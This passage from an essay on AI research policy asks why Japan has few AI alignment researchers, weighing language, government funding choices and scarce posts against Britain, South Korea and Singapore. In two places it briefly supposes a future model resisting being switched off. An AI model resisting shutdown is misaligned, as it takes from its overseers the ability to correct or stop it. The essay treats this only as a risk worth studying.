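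As in Japan, none of the OpenAI posts specifically in Seoul or Singapore is in alignment research. Companies tend to hire where experienced people already live, which benefits San Francisco and London and makes it harder for any new city to catch up.

### English papers and English forums

Many of the arguments about alignment first appeared in English on forums such as LessWrong, which could discourage Japanese academics. Reading long, informal arguments in a second language is tiring, and writing forum posts does little for a scientist's chances of promotion. A professor may also hesitate to cite a forum post in a grant application.

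Language has certainly divided the community in Tokyo, since AI Safety Tokyo meets in English and ALIGN's discussions are mainly in Japanese.

But language can't have stopped Japan's best machine-learning researchers from following the subject. Those at RIKEN AIP regularly publish in English at the main international conferences, where much alignment research now appears, so they can come across it without reading alignment forums. Automatic translation has also made the rest far easier to read. Comparing how often papers from Japan and from other non-English-speaking countries cite alignment forums would be a fairer test of the language explanation.

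The language barrier is probably higher outside universities. Koskinen writes that existential risk from AI is almost unheard of among Japanese politicians and the public, but has found many decision-makers willing to learn more. An official who wants to learn about loss of control is less likely than a RIKEN researcher to read a technical paper in English. This may matter more than what academics read, because officials decide which research gets public money.

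### What the government and industry paid for

The first AI Basic Plan warns that "Japan cannot afford to fall behind", as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out. The Cabinet Office's March 2026 slides explain how the country is supposed to catch up. People and companies would first use AI, and their experience would help developers improve it. Japan would then export "trustworthy AI", above all in robots and other machines.

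Under this plan, safety is meant to make products easier to sell. There are customers for a method that makes warehouse robots more dependable, but none for a study of whether a future model would resist being switched off. A study that advised against building something would be even less welcome. Researchers who need money choose topics that fit the available grants, and NEDO and GENIAC designed their grants for companies.

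J-AISI's priorities in fiscal 2025 were similar. It set up four groups to try out its methods, on robots, health care, data quality and conformity assessment, and more than 30 organisations joined. It says in its status report that users find work easier to understand and adopt when it covers how AI is used than when it only goes deeper into safety. Focusing on use is sensible for an institute that serves companies, but no other public body in Japan had the job of studying safety in more depth.

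The best evidence for this explanation is that J-AISI's work changed when the government's priorities did. As officials became more worried about cyberattacks, the Cabinet Office wanted the institute to move from guidelines to measurement tools and to put more emphasis on security. By October 2026 J-AISI was publishing tests of attack code, even though Japan still had no frontier laboratory and the research was still mostly in English. This evidence is limited because J-AISI's budget had also grown sharply, and the new work deals with misuse and hardly addresses alignment.

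Britain and Singapore, which also want their companies to use AI, have funded both its promotion and research on its dangers, so promotion doesn't have to crowd out that research. The Japanese government treated research that helps sell AI as if it would also cover risks that customers don't ask about, which may have been a mistake.

### Britain, South Korea and Singapore

If one of these explanations were enough by itself, countries with the same disadvantage should have equally little research. The table combines the model counts, the Cabinet Office's investment figures and the Emerging Technology Observatory's article counts. "Most-cited" refers to the Observatory's separate ranking of countries by highly cited articles. A country outside the top ten in that ranking can have no more of these articles than the country in tenth place.

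| | Japan | Britain | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark AI models, 2025 | None listed | 1 | 5 | None listed |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $0.93 billion | $4.52 billion | $1.33 billion | Not included |
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 931 | 2,471 | At most 931 | At most 931 |
| Most-cited safety articles | At most 99 | 313 | 99 | 165 |
| English is a main working language | No | Yes | No | Yes |

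Britain had almost every advantage. It also had more private money, with British AI firms raising $13.8 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD. The count of one landmark model for Britain is misleading, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain had so many advantages at once that we can't tell from its case which mattered most, but the order of events is informative. Oxford University had an institute on catastrophic risks from 2005 to 2024, and DeepMind began work in London in 2010, so when the government set up its own institute in 2023, it could recruit from an existing community. J-AISI started only a few months later, when Japan's community was about a year old.

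Singapore is the best evidence that a country can produce influential safety research without a frontier laboratory. At least 18% of its safety articles are among the most cited, against at most 11% of Japan's. Singapore chose some topics and created places for people to work on them. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* describes what it did in 2026. The country updated a published list of global research priorities for AI safety. Its safety hub, SASH, grew from a local centre into one that recruits experts in agents, verification and tests of frontier models, and built a prototype for AI verification. A Singaporean group, Neo Research, also published an independent audit of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model.

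Singapore had other advantages. Its researchers already work in English, and Stanford HAI ranks it with Switzerland as a world leader in AI researchers and developers per head. Language may still be part of the explanation, since the two countries that clearly outperform Japan both use English.

South Korea shares Japan's language problem and had only 43% more private investment, yet it has at least as many of the most-cited articles. Its science ministry signed a safety agreement with Anthropic in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), eight months after Japan signed a similar one. Neither the agreement nor the article counts show that South Korea does much research on catastrophic risk, since many of the articles could be about topics such as reliable image recognition. If it does more than Japan, language is a weaker explanation for Japan's lack of such research. If it does equally little despite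 its five landmark models, building advanced AI evidently doesn't lead to such research by itself.

The strongest explanations are the shortage of paid posts and the government's choice of what to fund. The two are closely connected because Japan had few private donors, which made the state the most likely source of the first posts. The lack of a frontier laboratory and low private investment may have made the government less interested, but neither prevented it from acting.

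### Is a small field a sensible division of labour?

Some people doubt that Japan needs many more researchers on catastrophic risk. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and their staff can study them from the inside. Japanese engineers are good at making cars and robots reliable, and everyone benefits when they improve. On this view, a young researcher in Tokyo who worries about catastrophe should join a team in London or San Francisco, where experienced colleagues and access to the models would make their work more useful.

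This is a good argument against copying Anthropic's alignment team. But a division of labour works only if the specialists share what they produce, and AI companies decide for themselves how much to publish. Under the planned law, Japanese officials would have to judge which foreign models are dangerous and whether their providers have taken adequate measures. They would need advisers who could find weaknesses in a company's safety report, and people usually learn that by doing similar research themselves.

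Takahashi (2024) calls Japan's minor role in alignment a missed opportunity, citing its large number of researchers, its influence as the only Asian member of the G7, and the value of different cultures in AI governance. Hayashi adds that outsiders can contribute because alignment and interpretability research is nearly independent of work on making models larger. He also asks whose values AI will follow, and expects American and Chinese priorities to come first. This concern is a good reason for Japanese people to help decide how a chatbot should behave, but it is less relevant to loss of control, since a model that resisted shutdown would be equally dangerous in any culture.

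Each researcher who goes abroad also leaves Japan with one fewer possible supervisor. But others could move to Japan. Koskinen has talked to dozens of people in the field who would rather work there than in London or the United States if they saw a realistic way to get funding, and thinks the country could plausibly become Asia's largest centre for AI safety. That is ambitious given Singapore's lead, but if even ten of those people came, the number working on alignment in Japan would roughly double.
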